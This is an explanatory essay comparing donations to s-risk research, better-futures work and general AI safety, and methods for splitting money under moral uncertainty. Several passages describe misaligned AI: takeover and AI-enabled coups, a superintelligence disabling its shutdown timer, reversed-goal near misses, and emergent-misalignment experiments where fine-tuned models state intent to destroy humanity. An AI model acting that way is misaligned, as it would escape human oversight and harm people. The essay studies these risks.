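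Forethought's budget is about twice what CLR and the Center for Reducing Suffering spend together. Forethought guesses that better-futures work is 10 to 100 times more neglected than work on survival, but s-risk work seems to receive even less money than better-futures work. CLR suggests that donors and researchers may drift toward working for a utopia because it is inspiring, while thinking about vast suffering is depressing.

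Much of Forethought's work concerns the next few years. It studies how AI systems should reason about ethics and respond to requests for help in seizing power, and it has advised companies on documents describing how their models should behave. It also wants companies to guard against AI-enabled coups, for example by detecting models with secret loyalties. Other projects cover space governance and deals that might persuade a misaligned AI not to take over. Some of this work protects survival as well as flourishing, so a donor who cares only about flourishing can't count all of its benefit.

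Moorhouse says his view of which of these topics Forethought should work on rarely depends on longtermism, because they could matter enormously within our own lifetimes. Preventing a coup would help people alive today, even if nobody can predict its effects on distant galaxies. Some s-risk work, such as CLR's experiments on malicious AI personas, also has near-term benefits, but the value of CLR's research on threats between very powerful AI systems depends more on what happens later.

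Forethought worries that superintelligent AI may arrive before its newer projects produce results, which could take years. It therefore thinks this work compares better with survival work if human-level AI is at least three years away. It is optimistic mainly because work on AI takeover also once looked intractable, until years of research and new organizations gave people useful things to do. It proposes starting with small versions of the large problems. For example, governments may soon have to decide who can mine asteroids, and those rules could become precedents for other star systems. S-risk researchers could make the same argument, since their field is also young and their experiments use today's models as stand-ins for more powerful ones.

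As with CLR, it is uncertain how much a donation to Forethought would fund work that would not happen otherwise. MacAskill and Trammell argued that private money is especially useful for better-futures work because Coefficient Giving would not want to fund many of these areas. But by the time of the fundraiser, Coefficient Giving had endorsed Forethought and was recommending it to other donors, who might fill the funding gap anyway.

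The two fields overlap most where one group could gain permanent control. A cruel dictator with advanced AI could cause astronomical suffering, and even a mild one could prevent a near-best future. Suppose a project against coups closes half a percent of the shortfall in F and removes 2 percent of the s-risk. In the illustration above, it would gain about 0.0045 + 0.00019w. That is more than the s-risk project gains, whatever the exchange rate. It is also more than the better-futures project gains once w passes about 24.

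Other better-futures projects could make s-risks worse. MacAskill wants advanced AI to have good, reflective values instead of merely accepting human control. An AI that cares about suffering could do a great deal of good, but CLR fears that a training error could reverse its goal and make it cause suffering. Plans to use distant galaxies well could encourage people to settle them before anyone knows how to prevent suffering there. A donor with a high exchange rate would want to distinguish these projects from the work on coups before funding the field as a whole.

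## Funding general AI safety work instead

AI safety researchers try to keep advanced AI systems from causing catastrophes. Much of their work is on alignment, which means getting a system to do what its developers intend. CLR's experiments belong to this field but are a tiny part of it. If ordinary alignment work already prevents most s-risks, a donor with $400,000 may achieve more by supporting it, and would also help protect people alive today. Dedicated s-risk research is worth paying for only if it adds something the larger field wouldn't produce.

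### What alignment would prevent

An AI whose goal has nothing to do with suffering could still cause great suffering. Max Daniel's notes for the Center on Long-Term Risk use the standard example of a superintelligent machine whose only goal is to make paperclips. It might assign work to sentient subprograms that learn through something like pain. Alignment would prevent this if the people in charge objected to it. It would also give them time to decide how to settle space without causing suffering. *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2017) argues that superintelligence could create s-risks or help prevent them.

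But an AI that follows human intentions can still cause suffering if those intentions are cruel or indifferent. If a company asks it to run shrimp farms as cheaply as possible, or to create a trillion digital workers, it will do so whether or not the shrimp and the workers suffer. *The moral blind spot in AI governance* warns that aligning AI with society's current values could preserve and amplify "our present moral blind spots". Alignment would also help a cruel ruler, who needs an AI that reliably follows orders.

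Leaving aside errors in the alignment itself, the overall effect is

fall in s-risk = Δ × (s_AI − s_human)

where Δ is the fall in the probability that people lose control of AI, s_AI is the chance of an s-risk if they lose control, and s_human is the chance if they keep it. Suppose a project lowers the probability of losing control by one in a million. If s_AI is 3 percent and s_human is 1 percent, the project lowers s-risk by 1 in 50 million. If s_human is 5 percent, it raises s-risk by the same amount.

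Most people have some sympathy for suffering beings, which an indifferent machine would lack, but people may also be more eager than such a machine to fill space with sentient life. The Center on Long-Term Risk concludes in its beginner's guide that alignment work is unlikely to be robustly positive for reducing s-risks, partly because of the errors that the formula leaves out.

### Near misses

An AI might end up caring about suffering but with its aim slightly or exactly wrong. Brian Tomasik explains this danger, which he calls a near miss, on his website Reducing Suffering. The argument runs as follows:

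1. Most possible goals have nothing to do with suffering, so an AI that pursued one of them would cause suffering only as a by-product.
2. To align an AI with human values, developers have to make happiness and suffering matter to its decisions.
3. A small error could then make the AI create suffering on purpose, or create vast numbers of miserable minds that it mistakes for happy ones.
4. The risk of a near miss is therefore close to zero if nobody works on alignment, rises as alignment improves, and falls back to zero once alignment is perfect.
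5. If the world hasn't yet reached the peak of that curve, further progress on alignment makes a near miss more likely.

In Tomasik's simplest example, a machine has a perfect formula for everything people value, but a stray minus sign makes it minimize the result, so it fills space with torment. In his milder example, people ask an AI to create as many happy creatures as it can, but its design for a happy mind is slightly wrong, and the creatures suffer from depression or anxiety. No single set of values is safest against both errors. A machine built only to maximize happiness wouldn't aim for suffering if its goal were reversed, but its goal would still favor mass-producing the faulty minds in the second example.

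People make similar mistakes without any AI. In 2016, hackers sent a fake security warning to the chairman of Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign. Charles Delavan, a campaign aide, meant to call the email "illegitimate" but typed "legitimate". A reply of gibberish would have been harmless, but this typo let the hackers into the account.

The OpenAI bug mentioned earlier, which in 2019 trained the language model GPT-2 to produce badly rated text, was a small-scale near miss. The ratings meant to steer the model away from bad text also contained the information needed to steer it toward such text. The case shows that such errors occur, but GPT-2 could only write text. An s-risk would also require the error to go unnoticed until the system was too powerful for anyone to correct.

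Tomasik gives a deliberately crude estimate of the danger. He supposes that the future will by default contain a millionth of the suffering it could contain. Teaching an AI to oppose suffering could then prevent at most that millionth, while a reversed goal would produce nearly the maximum. On these figures, teaching the AI this goal does more harm than good if the chance of a reversal is greater than one in a million.

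This makes near misses worth studying, but it's weak evidence that alignment research does harm. Developers can test for such errors, and Tomasik suggests having independent teams specify the goal separately. Today's language models also learn from many examples and ratings rather than from a single formula, although a reversed rating can still do damage, as OpenAI found. Near misses also aren't clearly worse than indifferent machines. An AI with almost human values might refuse to inflict the worst agony, which the paperclip machine's goal wouldn't rule out. Tomasik says he doesn't know enough to have firm opinions on how the two compare.

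A table with invented numbers shows how the risk could rise and then fall:

| Progress on alignment | Chance that the AI cares about suffering | Chance that its aim is badly wrong if it does | Risk of a near miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little | 10% | 2% | 0.2% |
| Partial | 50% | 1% | 0.5% |
| Advanced | 90% | 0.1% | 0.09% |

AI companies would try to give their systems acceptable values even without donor funding, so a donor has little influence over the second column. Grants that make errors less common reduce the risk in every row. A donor could also fund research on safeguards, such as designs that prevent a small error from producing a machine that pursues the worst possible outcome.

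### An AI that shuts down after 1,000 years

Daniel's notes for the Center on Long-Term Risk include a toy example of a measure that matters greatly for s-risks but hardly at all for extinction. In it, developers can make a superintelligent AI shut down after 1,000 years. If the AI kills everyone in its first year, the shutdown comes far too late to prevent extinction. But if the AI would otherwise torment a billion beings for a million years, the shutdown cuts the suffering from 10^15 years to 10^12, a reduction of 99.9 percent.

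The shutdown timer isn't a practical proposal, because a superintelligent AI would have reason to disable it or build a successor without one. The shutdown would also end any good the AI was doing, so people who hope for a flourishing future might oppose it. By contrast, a filter that stops a chatbot from explaining how to make a deadly virus lowers the risk of extinction but does almost nothing to prevent long-lasting torment. Daniel thought in 2017 that some existing AI safety work lowered both risks. Because projects differ in this way, a donor who wants to reduce suffering has to judge them individually rather than rely on the field's reputation.

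### Conflict between obedient machines

Alignment does little to stop AI systems from fighting each other. Two systems can do exactly what their developers want and still fight, because the developers are rivals or trained them with different ideas of fairness. Suppose two systems have to divide 100 units of resources. One insists on 50 because it considers equal shares fair, and the other insists on 60 because it contributed more. Their demands add up to 110, so they may end up in a war that both would have given up some resources to avoid.

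Besides the safe Pareto improvements that CLR studies, researchers have proposed several ways to prevent such failures. The systems could reveal private information, such as how strong they are, so that neither gambles on winning a war. They could also let each other read their code. Each could then run a program that cooperates only if the other's code shows it will cooperate too. Game theorists call this a program equilibrium.

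AI companies have some reason to do this research, since a war between their systems would be a disaster for them too. But the Center on Long-Term Risk argues that companies in a race neglect precautions against unlikely disasters if those precautions don't make their products better at ordinary tasks. It also says s-risk donors should prioritize a problem only if it is difficult or obscure enough that others might not solve it. Bargaining between very powerful systems seems to meet this condition today, but may not once ordinary AI agents negotiate with one another every day and companies lose money when talks break down. Even then, methods that prevent failed sales might not work against threats of torture.

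### Narrow training and broad malice

The other work that s-risk researchers consider distinctive aims to keep AI systems from becoming malicious. Training might reward systems that punish their rivals, much as evolution may have favored vengeful people. A model trained on human writing might also imitate human spite, and CLR's guide cites Microsoft's Bing chatbot as an example. Since 2025, most of the evidence has come from research on emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad behavior makes it misbehave in general.

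In the original experiment, researchers trained models on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code, with no indication in the examples that the code was unsafe. They then asked the models eight open-ended questions unrelated to programming. Drake and Eberstadt (2026) report in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* that about 20 percent of answers from OpenAI's GPT-4o and about 50 percent from the newer GPT-4.1 were misaligned. The misaligned answers ranged from misogyny to a stated intent to destroy humanity.

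Drake and Eberstadt repeated the experiment on a smaller open model, Qwen2.5-Coder, and found that 6.6 percent of its coherent answers were misaligned, close to the 4.7 percent the original researchers reported. They then tried two training methods on the general-purpose version of the model. With LoRA, which saves computing power by training a small set of added parameters, 3.4 percent of all answers were misaligned. Retraining every parameter on the same data reduced this to 0.3 percent.

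They also identified a pattern of internal activity, which they call a persona, that accompanied misaligned answers. Adding this pattern to a related model made 2.8 percent of its answers misaligned, compared with about 1.1 percent when they added a random pattern. Removing it from a model trained on openly harmful advice cut the rate from 21 to 10 percent. So the pattern causes some of the misaligned answers, but not all of them.

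Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, give reasons to doubt that malice fully explains the effect, which varies widely across questions. A question's score after the narrow training also tends to correlate weakly with the score the model would have had before its safety training. The model may therefore be partly losing that safety training rather than acquiring a hostile character. Zhang and colleagues also found some broad misalignment after training on the most popular answers from an online chemistry forum, though the least popular answers caused more. Drake and Eberstadt separated the two processes in their models and found that only the change in persona was specific to emergent misalignment.

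The effect is also easy to miss or suppress. Of six small models in *Activation Oracles* (2025), each trained on risky financial advice, bad medical advice or encouragement of dangerous sports, only one showed it at a significant rate, 18 percent. The paper attributes this to the ordinary chat data mixed into the training. In one of Drake and Eberstadt's tests, inoculation prompting, the remedy CLR helped develop, lowered the rate from 4.75 percent to zero. But when they tried another apparent remedy, steering a model away from the bad persona while training it on harmful medical advice, the rate rose from about 24 to 50 percent, and it rose in all three training runs.

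These experiments matter for s-risks because they show that developers can make a model broadly hostile without meaning to. None of them produced a model with a lasting aim of causing suffering, and hostile answers to a few questions are poor evidence of what a far more powerful system would do. AI companies have commercial reasons to prevent this behavior, since few customers want a hostile assistant. OpenAI has published a study of misaligned personas, and Anthropic has worked on inoculation prompting. Companies would therefore probably do much of this research without an s-risk donor's money, but they have less reason to study threats between superintelligent systems.

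### Money and people in the two fields

The online funding platform Manifund lists the main donors to AI safety in its *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026). The list's rough figures add up to about $570 million in 2025 and an expected $1.85 billion in 2026. The 2026 total counts some grants twice and includes $1 billion that Coefficient Giving has set aside for catastrophic risks in general, but it leaves out what AI companies spend on their own research. Shulman and Thornley's estimate of less than $100 million a year looks badly out of date even against the 2025 figure. CLR and the Center for Reducing Suffering together spend a little over $2 million.

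The difference in staff is smaller. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* estimates that the AI safety field has about 1,100 full-time positions, up from 400 in 2022. One reader thought the analysis had missed dozens of organizations. The estimate of fewer than 50 people working on s-risks dates from 2022, when the AI safety field had about eight times as many.

AI safety work may receive much more money. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimates that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and employees together hold about $370 billion in philanthropic assets, the technology news site TNW reported. If they gave away 10 percent a year and a tenth of that went to AI safety, the field's expected 2026 budget would triple. The best projects would then find funding sooner, so another $400,000 would achieve less.

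Some of the new money may reach s-risk work too. Macroscopic Ventures, which already supports CLR, plans to give up to $100 million in 2026 across its causes, including cooperation between advanced AI systems. Manifund notes that Macroscopic isn't looking for donations. Macroscopic could cover CLR's whole appeal with 0.4 percent of that budget, so a private donation may only replace money it would have given anyway. If Macroscopic is unwilling to fund the appeal, its reasons would help the donor decide whether to give.

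### A small share of a large effect

Suppose that $2 billion a year goes to general AI safety work and $2 million to dedicated s-risk work. A $400,000 grant would then be 1/5,000 of the AI safety budget or one-fifth of the s-risk budget. If each grant produces a proportional share of its field's results, the two grants reduce s-risk equally when a year of general AI safety work lowers s-risk 1,000 times as much as a year of dedicated work.

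Suppose, with invented numbers, that s-risks have a 1 percent chance of happening, that a year of AI safety work removes 1 percent of that risk, and that a year of dedicated s-risk work removes 0.001 percent. Each grant then lowers the risk by 1 in 50 million. The table shows how this result changes when one assumption changes at a time.

| Changed assumption | AI safety grant | S-risk grant |
|---|---|---|
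| None | 1 in 50 million | 1 in 50 million |
| AI safety work has a 40 percent chance of raising s-risk by as much as it would otherwise lower it | 1 in 250 million | 1 in 50 million |
| The next AI safety dollar does a tenth as much as the average one | 1 in 500 million | 1 in 50 million |
| Others would have produced 95 percent of the s-risk results anyway | 1 in 50 million | 1 in 1 billion |

The s-risk field, with about 50 people, could have less than a thousandth of the larger field's effect, even though that threshold seems low for researchers who work only on s-risks. This is especially likely if AI companies never adopt the field's proposals on bargaining. Part of the larger field's effect may also come from the smaller one, as happens when other researchers build on CLR's experiments.

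The earlier estimate for an s-risk grant was at most 1 in 10 billion because it started from the steps that a single grant has to get through. The calculation here starts from the effect of a whole field and divides it among grants, which gives a figure 200 times as high. A donor who used the first method for s-risks and the second for AI safety would favor AI safety by a factor of 200 only because the methods differ.

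### Whether alignment researchers should do the s-risk work

Lukas Gloor has suggested drawing on alignment researchers' expertise because he believes some of them have a comparative advantage in reducing s-risks. The first s-risk researchers chose the subject because of their moral views, so there was no reason to expect them to be unusually good at machine learning. But the most promising measures often depend on how the first very powerful AI systems will work and how developers will train them, which alignment researchers already study.

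Gloor has in mind researchers who think about how the whole transition to advanced AI may unfold, rather than those who prefer to focus on one technical problem. They also have to care enough about s-risks and have no better use for their time. He acknowledges that it may be too early to design safeguards for systems that nobody understands yet. In that case, these researchers can at least watch for when the work becomes practical.

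He also concedes that s-risk researchers have to foresee a world one step beyond the arrival of transformative AI, and that the reasons for thinking they can are brittle. He answers with a version of the lock-in argument. Agents keep pursuing their goals in many different circumstances, so influencing the goals of the first powerful systems may be enough. This answer has the same weakness as the lock-in argument, because researchers still have to know which goals are safer.

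Someone can be better at s-risk work without having a comparative advantage in it. Suppose an alignment researcher could produce either 10 units of progress on alignment or 4 on s-risks in a year, while an s-risk specialist could produce either 1 on alignment or 2 on s-risks. The alignment researcher is twice as good at s-risk work, but gives up 2.5 units of alignment progress for each unit of s-risk progress. The specialist gives up only half a unit, so the specialist should do the s-risk work. Gloor's argument is most convincing for alignment researchers who already have ideas about s-risks, since they would give up less alignment progress for each unit of s-risk progress. The gap in skills has also narrowed since CLR began running its own experiments on language models.

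Gloor points out that people who set out to find the worst possible scenarios tend to overestimate how likely and how severe those scenarios are. An alignment researcher who didn't enter the field to prevent s-risks might still help correct this bias, and a donor could pay for a few months of such a person's time with a fraction of $400,000.

Gloor doesn't think anyone has to first settle whether alignment work raises or lowers s-risks overall. He expects its net effect to be smaller than the effect of measures aimed directly at s-risks, so funders could support both. If alignment work raised the risk by 1 in a billion and a project against near misses lowered it by 3 in a billion, together they would lower it by 2 in a billion. This works only if the near-miss project is ready before developers build the systems it is meant to protect against.

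## Dividing money when moral views disagree

Many donors can't say which exchange rate between happiness and suffering is right. Take one with $400,000 who is 80 percent confident that the two count equally (w = 1) and 20 percent confident that suffering counts 1,000 times as much (w = 1,000). Philosophers call these degrees of confidence credences. To keep the example small, the donor chooses only between better-futures work and s-risk work, and the money buys the same fraction of each of the two large projects compared earlier. The projects' invented gains were:

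| Moral view | Credence | Better-futures work | S-risk work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights (w = 1) | 80% | 0.009 | 0.0001 |
| Suffering-focused (w = 1,000) | 20% | 0.009 | 0.095 |

If happiness and suffering count equally, better-futures work does about 95 times as much good as s-risk work. If suffering counts 1,000 times as much as happiness (w = 1,000), s-risk work does about ten times as much good as better-futures work. Depending on how the donor handles uncertainty between these views, s-risk work gets nothing, $80,000 or all of the money.

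### Maximizing expected moral value

The most popular method treats doubt about morality like doubt about the weather. The donor multiplies each view's score by its credence and adds up the results. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, call this maximizing expected choiceworthiness. Here it gives

s-risk work: 0.8 × 0.0001 + 0.2 × 0.095 ≈ 0.019

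better-futures work: 0.8 × 0.009 + 0.2 × 0.009 = 0.009

So the whole $400,000 goes to s-risk work, although the donor is 80 percent confident that better-futures work does far more good.

This result depends on an assumption about units. The table treats a unit of happiness as equally valuable on both views, so the suffering-focused view differs only in giving suffering 1,000 times the weight. But an exchange rate of 1,000 could equally mean that suffering has its ordinary weight and happiness a thousandth of it. Nothing in either view favors one reading, and they give opposite answers:

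| What the donor holds equal across the two views | Better-futures work | S-risk work |
|---|---|---|
| The value of a unit of happiness | 0.009 | 0.019 |
| The badness of a unit of suffering | 0.0072 | 0.0001 |
| The gap between the best and worst option | 0.8 | 0.2 |

The last row rescales each view so that its favorite option scores 1 and the other 0, which gives both views the same influence per unit of credence. A chapter of *Moral Uncertainty*, based on work by Owen Cotton-Barratt, William MacAskill and Toby Ord, covers statistical methods of this kind. Rescaling removes the arbitrary choice of unit, but also any information about how much is at stake. It can also make the scores depend on which options are listed, since adding a very bad one stretches a view's scale and shrinks the differences between the rest.

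MacAskill's doctoral thesis, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The difficulty of cross-theoretical aggregation* (2015), asks whether comparisons between moral theories are ever possible and what would make them true. It separates this from the question of what a person should do when such comparisons aren't possible. A donor who relies on the 0.019 figure has assumed an answer to the first question.

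Even if the units are right, views with higher stakes tend to determine the choice. With w at 1,000, s-risk work ranks higher once the donor has only about a 9 percent credence in the suffering-focused view. With w at a million, a credence of about 1 in 10,000 is enough. If the view holds that no amount of happiness can outweigh torture, any credence above zero might be enough. Baker (2024) explains in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism* that the method is fanatical because it copies expected value theory, which is itself fanatical.

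Supporters of s-risk work shouldn't find this very reassuring, because a view with higher stakes can favor other work too. Suppose the donor moves one percentage point of credence from the equal-weights view to a view on which the best possible future is 1,000 times as valuable as the table assumes. Better-futures work then scores about 0.1, five times as much as s-risk work, and the whole $400,000 moves again, this time to better-futures work.

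### Following the likeliest view

The donor could instead act on whichever view has the highest credence, a method known as "my favorite theory". S-risk work then gets no money. The method doesn't require comparing units of value across views, and an improbable view can't determine how the budget is spent, however high its stakes.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe two problems with it. First, it ignores stakes. If someone has 51 percent credence that one act is slightly better than another and 49 percent credence that it is enormously worse, the method still selects that act. Second, the answer depends on how one counts theories. The equal-weights view comes in several versions, which differ on whether happiness is pleasure, the satisfaction of desires or something else. If the donor divides the 80 percent evenly among five versions, each has 16 percent. The suffering-focused view is now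 the favorite, and all the money goes to s-risk work, even though the donor's beliefs have not changed.

### A moral parliament

A third method is to imagine a parliament in which each moral view has delegates in proportion to its credence, and the delegates have to agree on a budget. In the simplest outcome, each group spends its own share, so the suffering-focused fifth of the delegates gives $80,000 to s-risk work.

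Many people find it intuitive to split money between moral views in proportion to their credence in each. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, defend this intuition but show that a rigid split can go wrong. In one of their examples, Jane is torn equally between a view that tells her to fund a fertility program and one that tells her to fund contraception. If she gives half her savings to each, one adds as many births as the other prevents, so her money achieves nothing on either view. Both views also approve of malaria nets, although neither ranks them first. If a delegate represented each view, the two could agree to fund nets, which both would prefer to spending their shares separately.

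Greaves and Cotton-Barratt model such talks with the Nash bargaining solution, a standard tool of game theory. For each view, one measures how much better a proposed budget is than the outcome if talks fail. One then raises each gain to the power of the view's credence and picks the budget with the highest product. If x is the share for s-risk work, and failure means the worst available outcome on each view, the donor maximizes

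(1 − x)^0.8 × x^0.2

The product peaks at x = 0.2, or $80,000. Multiplying all of one view's scores by 1,000 multiplies every product by the same factor, so the peak does not move and nobody has to compare units across views.

However, nobody knows what "failure" means when the parties are imaginary. If it means that the donor gives nothing, the s-risk share falls to about $47,000. The suffering-focused delegates value better-futures work about a tenth as much as s-risk work, while the equal-weights delegates value s-risk work only about a hundredth as much as better-futures work. The suffering-focused delegates would therefore lose more from no donation, which weakens their bargaining position.

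The share could also be higher than $80,000. Kaczmarek and colleagues think that when someone faces a series of choices, it seems right to give priority in each one to the views on which that choice matters most. If this donation matters far more on the suffering-focused view than the donor's other decisions do, that view's delegates could give up influence over those decisions in exchange for a larger part of the $400,000.

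Kaczmarek and colleagues argue that bargaining avoids both fanaticism and comparisons between theories. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively conclude that bargaining is worse overall than at least one version of maximizing expected choiceworthiness, though they don't think the matter is clear-cut.

### Whether s-risk work is good on every view

In its beginner's guide, the Center on Long-Term Risk argues that s-risk work is unusually robust to moral uncertainty. People disagree about what makes a future wonderful, but on most moral views severe suffering should not happen. Under several methods for handling moral uncertainty, an act that is good on many views can be a better choice than the act that is best on the most likely view. S-risk work might therefore be a donor's best choice even if something else would be better on most views, including the donor's own.

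But agreement that something is good is little evidence of how good it is. Every plausible moral view also favors curing toothache. A compromise option has to rank high on most views to win, and whether s-risk work does is a separate question.

Suppose three moral views vote on four causes, each giving 3 points to its first choice, 2 to its second, 1 to its third and 0 to its last. If each view has a different favorite and all three rank s-risk work second, s-risk work gets 6 of the 18 points and wins. If one view ranks it second and the other two rank it third, it gets 4 points and loses, because the other three causes share 14 points and at least one of them must have 5 or more.

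Using the invented figures for long-run projects, s-risk work came second at w = 1, behind better-futures work and ahead of survival work. But someone who cares mainly about people alive today would put malaria nets first and might well put s-risk work last.

Defenders of s-risk work can reply that robustness depends as much on avoiding harm under each moral view as on ranking high. Preventing extinction makes the long-run future worse in expectation if the exchange rate w is high enough, while removing an s-risk makes it better at any w. CLR's guide says that moral uncertainty arguably favors improving the quality of future experiences over increasing their number. This is a good reason to prefer s-risk work to projects that only make the future longer or larger, but a weaker reason to prefer it to better-futures work, which also aims to improve quality, or to buying malaria nets, which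 is objectionable under few moral views.

The agreement also covers only the outcome, not the means. People with a low exchange rate might still reject the 1,000-year shutdown timer, for example. A donor who relies on robustness has to check that each project is acceptable on every view.

Moral uncertainty also supports work on preventing extinction, which MacAskill has argued is the most robust choice because of the option value discussed earlier. CLR replies in its guide that an AI system that permanently disempowered people would destroy that option value too, and might also cause an s-risk. If averting the s-risk is easier than keeping AI under human control, wanting to leave decisions to later generations doesn't clearly favor work on preventing extinction.

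### Why a community may fund what few members rank first

A community could have good reason to spend some money on s-risks even if hardly any of its members ranked them first.

Diminishing returns are one reason to divide money between causes. Imagine a community with $100 million whose members all rank global health first. Each $1 million for health prevents 10 units of harm, while the first $1 million for s-risk research would prevent 12, the second 6 and the third 3. The community should give $1 million to s-risk research and $99 million to health. A member with $400,000 doesn't have to split it in that ratio. They should give it all to s-risk research if the first $1 million there isn't fully funded, and all to health otherwise. Rethink Priorities' *Frequently asked questions* makes the related point that the ideal split depends on how much money there is to divide, because the best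 opportunities receive money first.

Comparative advantage is another reason, and it matters more for careers than for donations. A game theorist could reasonably work on AI bargaining while believing that global health is more important.

People with different values can also gain by cooperating. In their paper for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Althaus and Gloor ask everyone who works on s-risks to seek compromise with those who want humanity to have a cosmic future. They say s-risk reducers should deal with what could go wrong rather than fight attempts to ensure humanity's survival. They admit that some readers may find it unacceptable to rank anything above s-risks, but point out that other people disagree, often for legitimate reasons. They expect such an alliance to be better for both sides, because optimists and pessimists about the future both face the problem of people who don't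 care about it at all.

Both sides could gain from a compromise, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose pessimists could campaign against space settlement, which would leave them 2 units better off and the optimists 10 units worse off. If the optimists instead fund safeguards against s-risks, they lose 3 units and the pessimists gain 5. Compared with the campaign, the pessimists are 3 units better off and the optimists are 7 units better off.

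Such a bargain works only if both sides trust each other to keep it. It also gives people a reason to exaggerate how strongly they object, since the most troublesome opponents would get the best offers. Althaus and Gloor's version is safer in this respect because the s-risk reducers start by showing restraint rather than demanding payment. However, optimists may accept the restraint and contribute nothing in return.

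### Common-ground risk factors

Some s-risk researchers now recommend projects that people with many different aims already support. These researchers borrow the idea of a risk factor from medicine, where smoking raises the risk of several diseases. Hostility between powerful groups, a greater willingness to cause suffering, and rulers with sadistic or vengeful personalities could all make s-risks more likely. These factors could also lead to war or repression long before any s-risk occurred, so people who never think about s-risks also have reasons to reduce these factors.

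Bargaining theory gives this strategy some support. In an example from Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, each of two views has a favorite option worth 1 on that view and 0 on the other, and a third, shared option is worth 0.7 on both. With equal credences, the Nash solution puts all the money into the shared option. For the donor with credences of 80 and 20 percent, it would put about $267,000 into the shared option and $133,000 into the majority's favorite. The minority's favorite would get nothing, but the minority's delegates would be better off than if it got $80,000, because two-thirds of the money would go to something worth 0.7 to them. A project to prevent AI-enabled coups might be such a shared option.

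Advocates of the approach also think risk factors reinforce each other, so the best strategy is to keep all of them at fairly safe levels rather than to eliminate one. That doesn't follow from the reinforcement alone. Suppose the danger is the product of three factors, each at 9, for a total of 729. Lowering each factor by 2 points cuts the danger to 343, but lowering one factor by 6 points cuts it to 243. Spreading the effort is better only if each further point becomes much harder to remove, or if the worst outcomes happen only when several factors are high together. Both conditions seem plausible, but they need evidence.

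The bigger worry is that common-ground work is the least neglected part of the field because so many people want it done. If the world spends $200 million a year on calming political hostility, to take an invented figure, that work has to reduce s-risks 100 times as much as the $2 million spent on dedicated work for its average dollar to be equally effective. A donor therefore has to choose between work that many views support and work that few others will do, such as CLR's research on threats between AI systems.

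### How effective altruists divide their money

A 2024 comment on *How are resources in EA allocated across issues* cited estimates for 2023 as evidence that global health was still central to effective altruist funding. It also said that about two-thirds of the donations recorded by the pledge organization Giving What We Can from 2020 to 2022 went to global health and animal welfare. It cited a 2022 survey of members' opinions but said that much had probably changed since.

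Spending on catastrophic risks has since grown quickly. Manifund's total for AI safety in 2026 and GiveWell's expected grants for the year together come to nearly $3 billion. The two s-risk charities, CLR and the Center for Reducing Suffering, together spend a little over $2 million, so the other causes get roughly 1,400 times as much.

That is less than even a small minority would get in a parliament that divided money by the share of members holding each view. If one effective altruist in 100 ranked s-risk work first, their share of the $3 billion would be almost $30 million a year. The gap doesn't prove that the field should have more money, since CLR has struggled to fill posts at its present size and some AI safety work already lowers s-risks. But if the best opportunities in the field are even moderately good, the community seems to give very little weight to suffering-focused views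 in its spending.

Large funders try to avoid relying on a single view. Coefficient Giving has described an approach called worldview diversification, which means giving some resources to each of several worldviews, each combining moral beliefs with beliefs about facts. Kaczmarek and colleagues say this seems to follow the rule of splitting money by credence, though they find the stated rationale somewhat imprecise.

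### What the allocation tools show

Rethink Priorities' *Moral Parliament Tool* lets donors enter their credences in different worldviews and see how various methods would divide the money. The essay *We should be more uncertain about cause prioritization based on philosophical arguments* reports one set of results in which the moral beliefs and the facts stayed the same and only the method changed. One method gave at least 75 percent of the budget to global health, another gave at least that much to animal welfare, and a third gave at least that much to preventing global catastrophes. The essay concludes that the choice of method may matter more than the choice of moral theory, especially for people who are undecided among many theories.

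The results also depended on which projects were listed. Adding one on cruel forms of pest control to the essay's original nine changed the results substantially under the Borda count, the points rule used in the voting example above, but only slightly under the other methods.

In May 2026 Rethink Priorities launched the Cross-Cause Fund, which uses a similar model to divide donations among eight other funds. The model scores each fund under 14 worldviews and allocates the money in steps of $2 million, lowering a fund's score as the fund receives more. Rethink Priorities' *Methodology* lists six ways of combining the worldviews. The organization isn't sure which is best, so it takes a weighted average of their allocations, and it advises against giving any one method more than half the weight.

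Our donor could do the same. With equal weight on the three methods above, s-risk work would get the average of $400,000, $80,000 and $0, which is $160,000. With half the weight on the parliament and a quarter on each of the others, it would get $140,000. Averaging avoids the extremes, but the donor also has to choose the weights and has no good way to check them.

Long-run stakes affect the Cross-Cause Fund much as they affected the 0.019 figure. Replying to a reader, Rethink Priorities confirmed that funds working on catastrophes score very high if effects more than 500 years away get any meaningful weight. The model limits those funds' share of the budget by including worldviews that give the far future no weight. Animal welfare currently gets a relatively large share, partly because its effects are easier to observe.

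According to Webster in *Cross-Cause Fund*, the fund had distributed more than $700,000 by its first report. None of that went to a fund dedicated to s-risks, because the model doesn't include one. The model also measures work on catastrophes in expected years of life saved, so a project that prevented vast suffering without saving any lives would score zero. Rethink Priorities intends to vet Macroscopic Ventures, which already supports CLR, for inclusion later.
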